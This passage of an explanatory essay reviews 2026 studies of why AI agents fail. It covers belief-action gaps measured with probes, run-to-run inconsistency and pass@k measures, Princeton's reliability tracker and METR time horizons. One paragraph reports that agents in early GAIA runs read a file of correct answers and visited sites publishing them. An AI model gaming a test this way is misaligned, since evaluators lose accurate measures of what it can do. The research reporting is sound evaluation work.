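These are old models, and the comparison overstates what they knew. Every question in the test was flawed, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100% on the direct question. Asking about a flaw also prompts the model to look for one. The models could find most of the flaws when prompted to look, but they may not have noticed them while answering. A booking agent with the same weakness would explain the baggage rules correctly when asked, but forget to check them when buying a ticket.

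### A key, a door and a wall

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what a model knows without relying only on its answers. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The model has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. Before each move, it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key. They recorded 3,194 decisions and, at each step, also made the model choose a move before reasoning.

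The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes. A probe is a small program trained to read one piece of information, such as the agent's position, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probes produced a probability for every possible state of the game. The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the model's moves how much it seemed to value each state.

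With both estimates, they could calculate the regret of a move, meaning how much value it gives up compared with the best available move. Let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the value of the state that move *a* leads to from state *s*, and let **E** be the average over the states that the probes consider possible. The expected regret Δ of move *a* then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_{b}\mathbf{E}[V(s,b)] - \mathbf{E}[V(s,a)]}_{R} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbf{E}[\max_{b}V(s,b)] - \max_{b}\mathbf{E}[V(s,b)]}_{I}$$

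The first part, *R*, is the belief-action gap. It measures how much worse the move is than the best one the agent could have chosen given its beliefs. The second part, *I*, is the value of knowing the state, or how much better the agent could do with no uncertainty.

For example, suppose an agent is 60% sure that the key is to its right and 40% sure that it is above. Moving toward the key is worth 1 and any other move is worth 0. If the agent moves up, its expected regret is 0.6. Moving right is worth 0.6 on average and moving up is worth 0.4, so the belief-action gap is 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from the agent's uncertainty, because knowing where the key is would raise the best achievable value from 0.6 to 1.

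Reasoning cut the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. In states left out of their training, the probes found the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The model's moves therefore fitted the decoded beliefs better even though those beliefs were vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not improve the moves simply by giving the model a sharper picture of the grid.

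In the three most striking cases, the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked it about the cell ahead, it correctly reported a wall each time. But three cases are very few, and they come from 13 decisions chosen mostly because the model had failed. The researchers also asked about the wall in a separate request, and the flawed science questions show that a direct question can make a model notice what it would otherwise miss.

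A larger test supports the same point. The researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning to find out which move it preferred, and in some of these decisions they also asked six questions about the current state. The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those changes. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it answered all six questions correctly throughout. New mistakes about these facts therefore did not cause most of the changes.

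### What probes can show

A probe can decode information that the model does not use. In the grid world, the model had the whole map in its context, so its activations were bound to contain some trace of the agent's position.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, show that such a trace may explain little. They gave small models arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their probes scored above 0.98 at telling altered problems from clean ones, but close to 0.5 at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The models' activations contained a sign of the error whether or not the models recovered from it, so the presence of that information does not explain why some runs failed.

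Okcu and colleagues found something similar when they tried to change the model's moves. When they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model usually switched to that move, even when it had been more than 95% sure of another (62.5% of cases). They also edited activations from which they could predict how decided the model was. Pushing these activations toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Other kinds of edit might work better, but the words in the model's reasoning clearly influenced its moves more than the edited activations did.

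The drop in decoded precision may also have another explanation. The probes read the last three tokens of the prompt before the model reasons, and the last three tokens of the reasoning afterward. The model can attend to the map at any time, so it doesn't need to keep its exact position in those last tokens. Less precise decoding from them doesn't mean that the model was less certain of its position.

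The estimate of the model's preferences is weaker still. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The belief-action gap depends on these values, so a move that looks inconsistent may reflect a preference that the estimate missed. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so 0.467 and 0.268 are not strictly in the same units.

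In a control experiment set in a similar world with four rooms, the researchers trained the same kind of value model to predict the best moves instead of the agent's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to choose well, yet the agent often chose worse moves. This makes the gap harder to dismiss, but it too shows only that the information was available.

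### Facts without a decision

Gemma2 27B and gpt-oss-20b are both small, and Gemma2 does not think before it answers unless prompted to, so newer and larger models could behave differently. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested OpenAI's thinking model GPT-6.1 and 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning. They used 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other work. For each situation, they asked the model what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded.

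GPT-6.1 chose the right action 88% of the time. It chose wrongly 10% of the time when it had all the facts right and 30% of the time when it had at least one wrong, so misreading the situation made an error about three times as likely. In 85% of its errors, it had answered every factual question correctly. That doesn't by itself show a wide gap between knowing and doing, because GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94% of all situations, and the share would have been about 94% if its errors had nothing to do with the facts.

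Many of the apparent errors were also good choices that the answer key had left out. The researchers worked out the consequences of each action in the three simulated worlds and found that GPT-6.1's "wrong" action was as good as the listed one in 34%, 64% and 96% of the cases where it had the facts right. In customer service, it often checked with the customer again instead of making a change the customer had just confirmed. The benchmark counts this as an error, but a company might prefer it.

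Even a real error after correct answers is weak evidence that a model fails to act on what it knows, unless those answers determine the correct action. If two situations have the same answers but require different actions, a model can know all the answers and still have no way to choose between the actions. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined a single correct action. The table compares GPT-6.1 with JEV, one of the fast systems.

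| What the model received | JEV | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full record of events | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| The facts alone | 100% | 100% |
| The full record plus the model's own answers about the facts | 96.8% | 93.1% |

JEV has a clear knowing-doing gap. It could read the facts from the record and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed when it had to do both together. Supplying its own answers about the facts nearly eliminated these failures. GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from its own answers, because in 60 of its 86 errors it had misread at least one of the four facts. Thinking before acting seems to have closed most of the gap in this test, much as it removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment.

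JEV's failures in ordinary household tasks were different. Adding the relevant facts to its prompt raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or heating it, raised accuracy by 16 points. When asked to name the next sub-goal, JEV was right only two thirds of the time. This is a planning failure by Sinha and colleagues' definitions, because JEV had the location of everything but often failed to identify the next step.

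### Seeing a problem and paying to fix it

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested four large models of 2026 on a job that lasts 26 simulated weeks, which gives a model more room to respond too much or too little than a single decision does. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer and has to infer problems such as a shift in demand, a failed supplier or a congested port from noisy weekly figures. With every order, it must write down what it thinks is happening.

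The researchers compared each agent's costs with those of two programs. One follows a simple restocking rule and ignores every warning sign, and the other calculates the probability of each hidden problem and acts on it, using the same weekly figures as the agent. The skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{calculating}}},$$

where *C* is total cost. An agent that does no better than the simple rule scores 0, and one that matches the calculating program scores 1. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the calculating program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a score of 0.26.

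| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at spotting problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs were very different. Two of them did worse on average than a rule that doesn't use any detection. The calculating program had the advantage of knowing the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words. Each model played each scenario only once. Neither fact explains why models with the same information and similar diagnoses had such different costs.

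Deb and Krishnan also report that, in scenarios with long disruptions, the importer ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly named a problem. They warn against reading this as a failure to act, because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to survive, and a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier.

The models' written reasons are more informative. In one run, Claude correctly reported that the port was congested. With no stock left, it then decided against ordering more because 104 units were already on the way, though those units were stuck behind the same congestion. Claude acted on its conclusion, but the conclusion was wrong because it had not connected two facts in its own notes. This is closer to a reasoning error than to a gap between knowing and doing.

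DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake. It correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, then fixed its freight rates for four weeks and paid for air freight. It also ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. The model diagnosed the problem but misjudged how much it was worth paying to solve it, as the third view would predict.

GPT-5.4 often named a problem but did nothing specific about it. In 87% of the scenarios with a jump in freight prices, it never fixed its rates. It still had the highest average score of the four models, so doing nothing may sometimes have been the better choice.

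## What it means when a model succeeds on one run and fails on the next

Deb and Krishnan ran each model through each stock-ordering scenario only once, so nobody knows whether Claude would have repeated its mistake about the congested port. When researchers do repeat a test, the same agent often succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others. Many people conclude from the successes that the model is able to do the task, and that its failures must be due to unreliability.

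If this is right, agents fail at a lot of work they can already do, and engineers should concentrate on making them more reliable. The conclusion also seems to favor the execution view, since failing a task after completing it once looks more like carelessness than ignorance. But one success can be luck, and if each test has only a few runs, a model can fail for the same reason every time without anyone noticing.

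### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each succeeds on 60% of its attempts. One always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40. The other has a 60% chance on every task, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Five attempts at each task tell them apart:

| | Always solves the same 60 tasks | Has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
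| Success on a single try | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 60% | 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>, about 99% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 60% | 0.6<sup>5</sup>, about 8% |

The agent that always fails the same 40 tasks gains nothing from trying them again. It needs something else, such as a fact, a tool or a better model.

The agent with a 60% chance of success on every task needs a way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. If a program can check the results, the agent can retry until one passes, and it will solve 99% of the tasks within five tries. Without a check, the agent has to choose among its results, and a majority vote doesn't help much, because at least three of five attempts will be right on just 68% of the tasks.

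Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure that shows the difference directly. They choose a threshold τ and count the share of tasks that a model solves at least that often, which they call Cover@τ. The agent with 60 dependable tasks scores 60% at every threshold above zero. The other agent scores 100% at thresholds up to 60% and zero beyond that. Averaged over all thresholds, both score 60%, which is their ordinary success rate. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@*k* is also an average over thresholds, but a lopsided one:

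$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau.$$

As *k* grows, the weight *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup> shifts toward thresholds near zero. With hundreds of tries, pass@*k* measures little except whether the model ever succeeds.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs per problem for each setup. Mistral's Devstral-2 succeeded 63.5% of the time in one harness. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, its pass@5 would have been 99% and its pass^5 10%. The actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. So in a typical set of five tries, it solved about half the problems every time, failed about a quarter every time, and solved the rest only some of the time.

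An agent's results can vary between runs even without randomness in the model's word choice. When Bjarnason and colleagues removed that randomness, results still varied, partly because of rounding in the computers that run the model. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also got worse, solving 20.4% of the problems instead of 31.4%. Some of its successes had depended on trying something other than its most likely first idea.

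### Lee's comparison of good and bad runs

Lee (2026) makes the most detailed argument that inconsistent agents have the ability they need, in *Capable but Unreliable*. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 jobs in applications such as calendars, online shops and course websites. The jobs average about 20 rounds of tool calls. Each of 22 models attempted each job three times.

Lee looked at cases where the same model both succeeded and failed at the same job. Differences in model ability or job difficulty cannot explain these cases, which leaves the question of what the model did differently on the runs that failed.

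To answer it, Lee defines a canonical tool set for each job, consisting of the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. A model's own successes could bias this standard in its favor, so Lee leaves out every run by models of the same family. A run that uses the set of tools *T* on a job with canonical set *C* has an adherence of

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|},$$

which is the number of tools the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the canonical set has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5. The order of the calls makes no difference.

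Successful runs had an average adherence to the canonical tools 0.060 higher than failed runs by the same model on the same job. Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of success. The effect is clear on average, but in about 40% of cases the successful runs kept no closer to the canonical tools than the failed ones did.

Halfway through the runs, Lee could not distinguish the successful ones from the failed ones by their adherence. A small gap was detectable three quarters of the way through, and it was clear by the end. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually instead of taking one wrong turn near the start. A call to a tool outside the canonical set made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. This seems related to self-conditioning, in which a model's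 earlier errors lead to more errors.

In one pair of runs, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on the programming site GitHub from a file of data. Both runs began with four calls to the same data-fetching tool. In the successful run, the model then wrote its output file and declared the job done, after six steps in total. In the failed run, it kept fetching, switched to a tool for reading web pages, and reached 38 steps without writing the file.

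### How many failures came from inconsistent agents

Lee's own figures show how far the argument reaches. Of the 2,286 pairs of a model and a job with three complete runs, most were not inconsistent at all:

| Successes in three runs | Pairs | Share of pairs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,485 | 65.0% | 4,455 |
| One | 267 | 11.7% | 534 |
| Two | 248 | 10.8% | 248 |
| Three | 286 | 12.5% | 0 |

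The mixed pairs, with one or two successes, make up 22.5% of all pairs. They produced 782 of the 5,237 failed runs, or about 15%. The other 85% came from pairs in which the model never succeeded, which Lee treats as gaps in capability. So even on Lee's terms, "capable but unreliable" describes a minority of the failures. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, the share was about a quarter.

But three failures in a row do not prove that a model can't do a task. A model with a 20% chance of success on each run will fail all three runs 51% of the time (0.8<sup>3</sup>). Some of the pairs that always failed would have become mixed pairs with a few more runs.

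The table also limits how many such pairs there can be. Among pairs with a 20% chance of success, about 51% should fail every time and 38% should succeed exactly once, a ratio of four to three. The ratio is lower for pairs with a better chance. Only 267 pairs succeeded exactly once, so pairs with a chance of 20% or more can account for at most about 356 of the 1,485 that always failed. Counting those as capable too raises the share of failed runs that came from capable models from 15% to at most about 35%.

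A model with only a 5% chance of success on each run, however, fails three times in a row 86% of the time, so nearly all the pairs that always failed could have had a chance that small. Whether most of Toolathlon's failures show a lack of ability therefore depends on whether a model that succeeds once in 20 tries counts as able to do the task.

Agents can lose both capability and reliability when a task becomes harder. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the two by running each task four times. Suppose a model used to solve nine tasks out of ten on all four runs. It has lost capability if it now solves only six, still on all four runs, and it has lost reliability if it now solves each of the nine at least once but none on all four runs. With several difficulties combined, the share of tasks solved at least once fell for all 13 models, so reduced reliability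 alone could not explain their lower scores.

### Whether leaving the usual tools causes failure

Lee calls the comparison a natural experiment because how each run goes depends on chance. That is a good reason to think that small random differences can turn a success into a failure, but a weaker reason to think that they do so by leading the agent away from the canonical tool set. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome. For example, misunderstanding the instructions at the start would probably cause an agent both to choose unusual tools and to fail.

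Low adherence can also be a result of failure rather than its cause. The canonical set for the GitHub job had three tools, including one for writing the file and one for declaring the job done. A run that gets stuck before the end never uses either of those two. Its adherence will be low because it failed, and the gap will show up late, when other runs are finishing. Lee takes this same pattern as evidence of gradual drift.

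The 22.7-point figure has a similar weakness. Agents often call one tool several times in a row, as when they open five web pages to compare prices. If that tool is outside the canonical set, each call will tend to follow another call outside the set, even when nothing has gone wrong. Lee did find a somewhat stronger effect in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7), but ordinary repetition could still account for most of the effect.

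Lee's measure also misses differences in how agents use tools, because it records only the tools' names. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to change a part of the web framework Django. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens in both, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. Both runs then called the same tool, but the first searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, looked more carefully at how the code was organized and solved the problem.

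Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their text. This is consistent with Lee, because two successful runs also soon differ in wording, and most such differences are harmless. But it shows that something can decide a run's outcome well before the effect is visible in its choice of tools.

The doubts about cause matter for Lee's proposed remedy, a monitor that would measure adherence three quarters of the way through each run and restart the lowest-scoring third. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%.

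Nobody has run this monitor. The estimate comes from a statistical model, which assumes that a restarted run would stay as close to the canonical tools as successful runs do. But a restart is another attempt by the same language model, and it may fail again. Runs in the mixed pairs succeeded about 49% of the time on average, so a gain of four or five points is more plausible. The monitor would also need several successful runs of the same job to establish which tools belong in the set, and a way to detect when a run was three quarters finished. A company could supply both for a job that an agent does thousands of times, but neither for a new job.

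### Easy questions asked many times

Inconsistency is easier to trace to the model itself in *Humanity's First Exam*, because Kelly and colleagues used questions that involve no tools. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would get a question right four times out of four. The strict measure requires a model to be right on all 16 tries in a family, four for each question.

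The five best models' drop from about 97% on a single try to 86% on the strict measure looks like evidence of unsteadiness, but for the best model it is mostly something else:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right on all 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
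| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the agent that always fails the same tasks. It got about 2% of the questions wrong on all four tries, and its answers varied on only 0.4%. It got all 16 answers right for 92% of the families, but would have done so for only 70% if its errors had fallen at random. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is closer to the agent with a chance of success on every task, since its answers varied on 31% of the questions. On average across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model never got right in six tries.

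Kelly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, since the top models get at least one answer right in almost every family. But one right answer in 16 is a very low standard. A model that could count the mugs in only one of the four pictures would meet it.

There is better evidence that the models do not lack whole skills. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. In most families with any wrong answer, the 12 best models had trouble with just one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one particular question. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries at that question, and 11 on the other three combined.

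Many of these failures are therefore narrow and stable, rather than random slips or signs of a missing general skill. Something about a particular picture or wording triggers them. Asking the model the same question again will not help, and testing it on three similar questions may not reveal the problem.

The cause is usually a visual error. Such errors accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers, and the most common kind was misjudging positions and directions, followed by miscounting objects. A language model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes, but a second model that repeated the work arrived at 72%. More reasoning hardly helped on visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the strict measure rose only from 67% to 70% on these questions, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic ones.

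The three views of agent failure mostly leave out perception. Perception matters when an agent books flights by looking at a website, because it might misread which seats on the map are taken. It matters much less when the agent receives the list of seats as text, so failures on text-based jobs need another explanation.

A few of the errors do fit the three views. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the detail that made this one different, or accepted a false premise, much as Sotala would expect. Models also failed 132 times to carry out simple text procedures, and nearly all of these failures came from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote a different one. These are clear execution slips, and the leading models made very few of them.

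### How often a model must succeed to count as able

People are not perfectly consistent on these questions either. On the original questions in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three out of four people solved. They never asked one person the same question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. On one question that did not make the final set, three out of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Nobody would conclude that those people can't recognize capital letters, because being able to do something doesn't require succeeding every time.

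Showing that a model can solve a problem takes more than one success, because a model can succeed by luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. Random guessing among those answers would be right at least once in 100 tries 97% of the time. With 8,192 tries per problem, the model solved every problem at least once. On a harder set of the same kind, it still did well when the researchers required only a very low success rate, but its score fell sharply when they required success on just 2.5% of tries.

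*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if a model's chance of success is above zero by a set margin. The choice of margin can change the conclusion. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries.

A single success also proves more when the task is hard to complete by accident. An agent that completes 20 rounds of tool calls and leaves an online shop's records exactly right almost certainly did not do so by chance. One success in three attempts at a Toolathlon task is therefore much better evidence of ability than one right number in a hundred guesses.

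In practice, how often a model must succeed before we say it can do a task depends on whether anyone can recognize a good result. We can reasonably say that a model with a 20% chance of proving a theorem can prove it, because a proof checker will pick out a correct attempt. But we wouldn't say that an agent can book flights if it had only a 20% chance of booking the right one.

An agent can carry out every step of a successful run correctly without fully understanding the request. Suppose a traveler asks for a flight "without a long layover", and the agent sometimes treats three hours as long and sometimes doesn't. It may book the right flight half the time, but if it doesn't know which reading the traveler would prefer, it is guessing at the one point that requires judgment. Its record of successes and failures would look the same as that of an agent that understood the request but was careless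 half the time.

Repeated runs cannot separate these two agents, but a researcher could tell them apart by showing each agent one of its good bookings and one of its bad ones, without saying which is which, and asking it to pick the better one. The careless agent should usually pick the good booking. The guessing agent would do no better than chance, and more attempts would help it only if someone else chose among them.

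## Whether more capable models become more reliable

A stronger language model might improve both an agent that is careless half the time and one that is guessing half the time. On one view, stronger models will make agents reliable without separate work on reliability, because a model that knows more and reasons better makes fewer mistakes of every kind. On the opposing view, a stronger model mostly increases the number of tasks an agent can sometimes do, and people will be able to depend on it only if developers train and test for reliability itself.

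There is a large body of evidence on each side. Researchers at Princeton University found that reliability barely improved over two years, even as success rates climbed. But METR has found that agents can complete increasingly long tasks, at both 50% and 80% success rates.

### Five runs of every task

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and handling files, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

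To measure consistency, the researchers had each agent attempt every task five times under the same conditions. To test robustness, they reworded every request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. They measured predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it was, and safety by having a language model check the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

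If an agent succeeds on a share *p̂*<sub>*t*</sub> of its runs at task *t*, its outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2.$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two do. The formula measures only whether the outcomes match, so five failures score the same as five successes. An agent that solves the same 60 of 100 tasks in every run scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has an expected score of about 0.23 with five runs, because some outcomes match by chance, and its score approaches 0.04 as the number of runs grows.

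An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its consistency scores are too low. The group explains the correction on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the group's latest results.

Some parts of reliability improved. Recent models break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. They are also better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. From the start, most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still gave different results when the researchers merely reworded the request.

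Outcome consistency and discrimination both improved little. Discrimination is the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a task it got right than in one it got wrong, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which tasks it got wrong.

The tracker's scores for five of the agents, averaged over both benchmarks, show how unevenly these qualities go together:

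| Tasks solved | Outcome consistency | Consistency in the order of actions | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The agent in the top row solved more tasks than any other, but its confidence was almost useless for predicting which tasks it had solved. An agent that solved 80% of tasks and claimed to be certain after every one would have the same calibration and only slightly worse discrimination.

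### Why smaller models can look consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs differ more. The table gives this some support, since the agent that solved 80.0% of its tasks varied the order of its actions more than the one that solved 27.6%. This variation does no harm if every sequence of actions leads to the right result, though it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

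For outcomes, a simpler explanation is that consistency is high for both the weakest and the strongest agents. The weakest agent in the table scores 0.80 mainly because it nearly always fails, and the agent that solves about half its tasks scores lowest. A model that improves from nearly always failing to solving about half its tasks will usually become less consistent by this formula, and further improvement will make it more consistent. Comparing a very weak model with a strong one can therefore make it seem that consistency has not changed.

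Results on GAIA's three difficulty levels fit this explanation. Agents' consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder, whereas Rabanser and colleagues had expected it to be lowest at medium difficulty. This pattern would occur if, on harder tasks, weak models came closer to failing every time and strong models succeeded less consistently.

The settings may also have favored some models. The experimenters turned off randomness in word choice where they could, but this was not possible for thinking models, which reason before answering, so those models ran at their default settings. Thinking models were still generally more reliable than the others, though they led by less in reliability than in accuracy.

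### Whether reliability is redundant

Agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictably they fail, unless that rate is perfect. A model that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability separately would be unnecessary for such a model, since its capability would already make it reliable, but they think this has no practical importance. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

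The tracker's results support the objection more than this answer implies. Its four most accurate agents also have the four highest overall reliability scores, and its least accurate agent has the lowest. The claim that reliability lags is based on reliability varying less than accuracy across the 15 agents. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while the share of tasks solved ranges from 17% to 80%.

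That comparison is hard to interpret because the scales are different. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the average had little room to rise. The predictability score, by contrast, depends on the squared difference between stated confidence and the result, so an agent that always claims certainty gets a score equal to its success rate. Part of any increase in reliability therefore comes automatically from solving more tasks.

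The detailed scores are better evidence than the average. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve more GAIA questions than the models they replaced, but a Princeton University study found them no more reliable on that benchmark. On τ-bench, new models made small gains in reliability. As of late November 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest models on the tracker, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study doesn't show whether the much stronger models released since then are more reliable.

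The final results correct a flaw in the earlier GAIA runs. The agents had access to a file containing the right answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites that published them. The researchers blocked access to both the file and the websites. They also fixed faults in the harness, one of which had made agents fail every task involving a certain kind of spreadsheet.

The Princeton group used only one harness for each benchmark, and another might produce different scores. Two benchmarks are also a narrow sample of what agents do. The group suspects that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately worked on them, but companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this. If the group is right, consistency and discrimination may also improve once developers make them a goal.

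### How METR measures a time horizon

To find how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the time. The set METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

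A note on the method by METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to these results. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, which is always shorter than *h*.

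A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The people are new to each task, so someone who already knew the program might need much less time.

METR's estimates for some leading models, with the second horizon as a share of the first, are as follows:

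| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 17% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 20% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10% |
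| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% |

The 50% horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. The 80% horizon has grown about as fast. It rose from 10 minutes to over three hours in the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, doubling every 3.3 months.

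The growth in time horizons looks like a clear case of reliability following capability. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes it mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with gains in logical reasoning and tool use. If so, reliability and capability can hardly be separate, because an agent can't finish a long job without getting most of its steps right.

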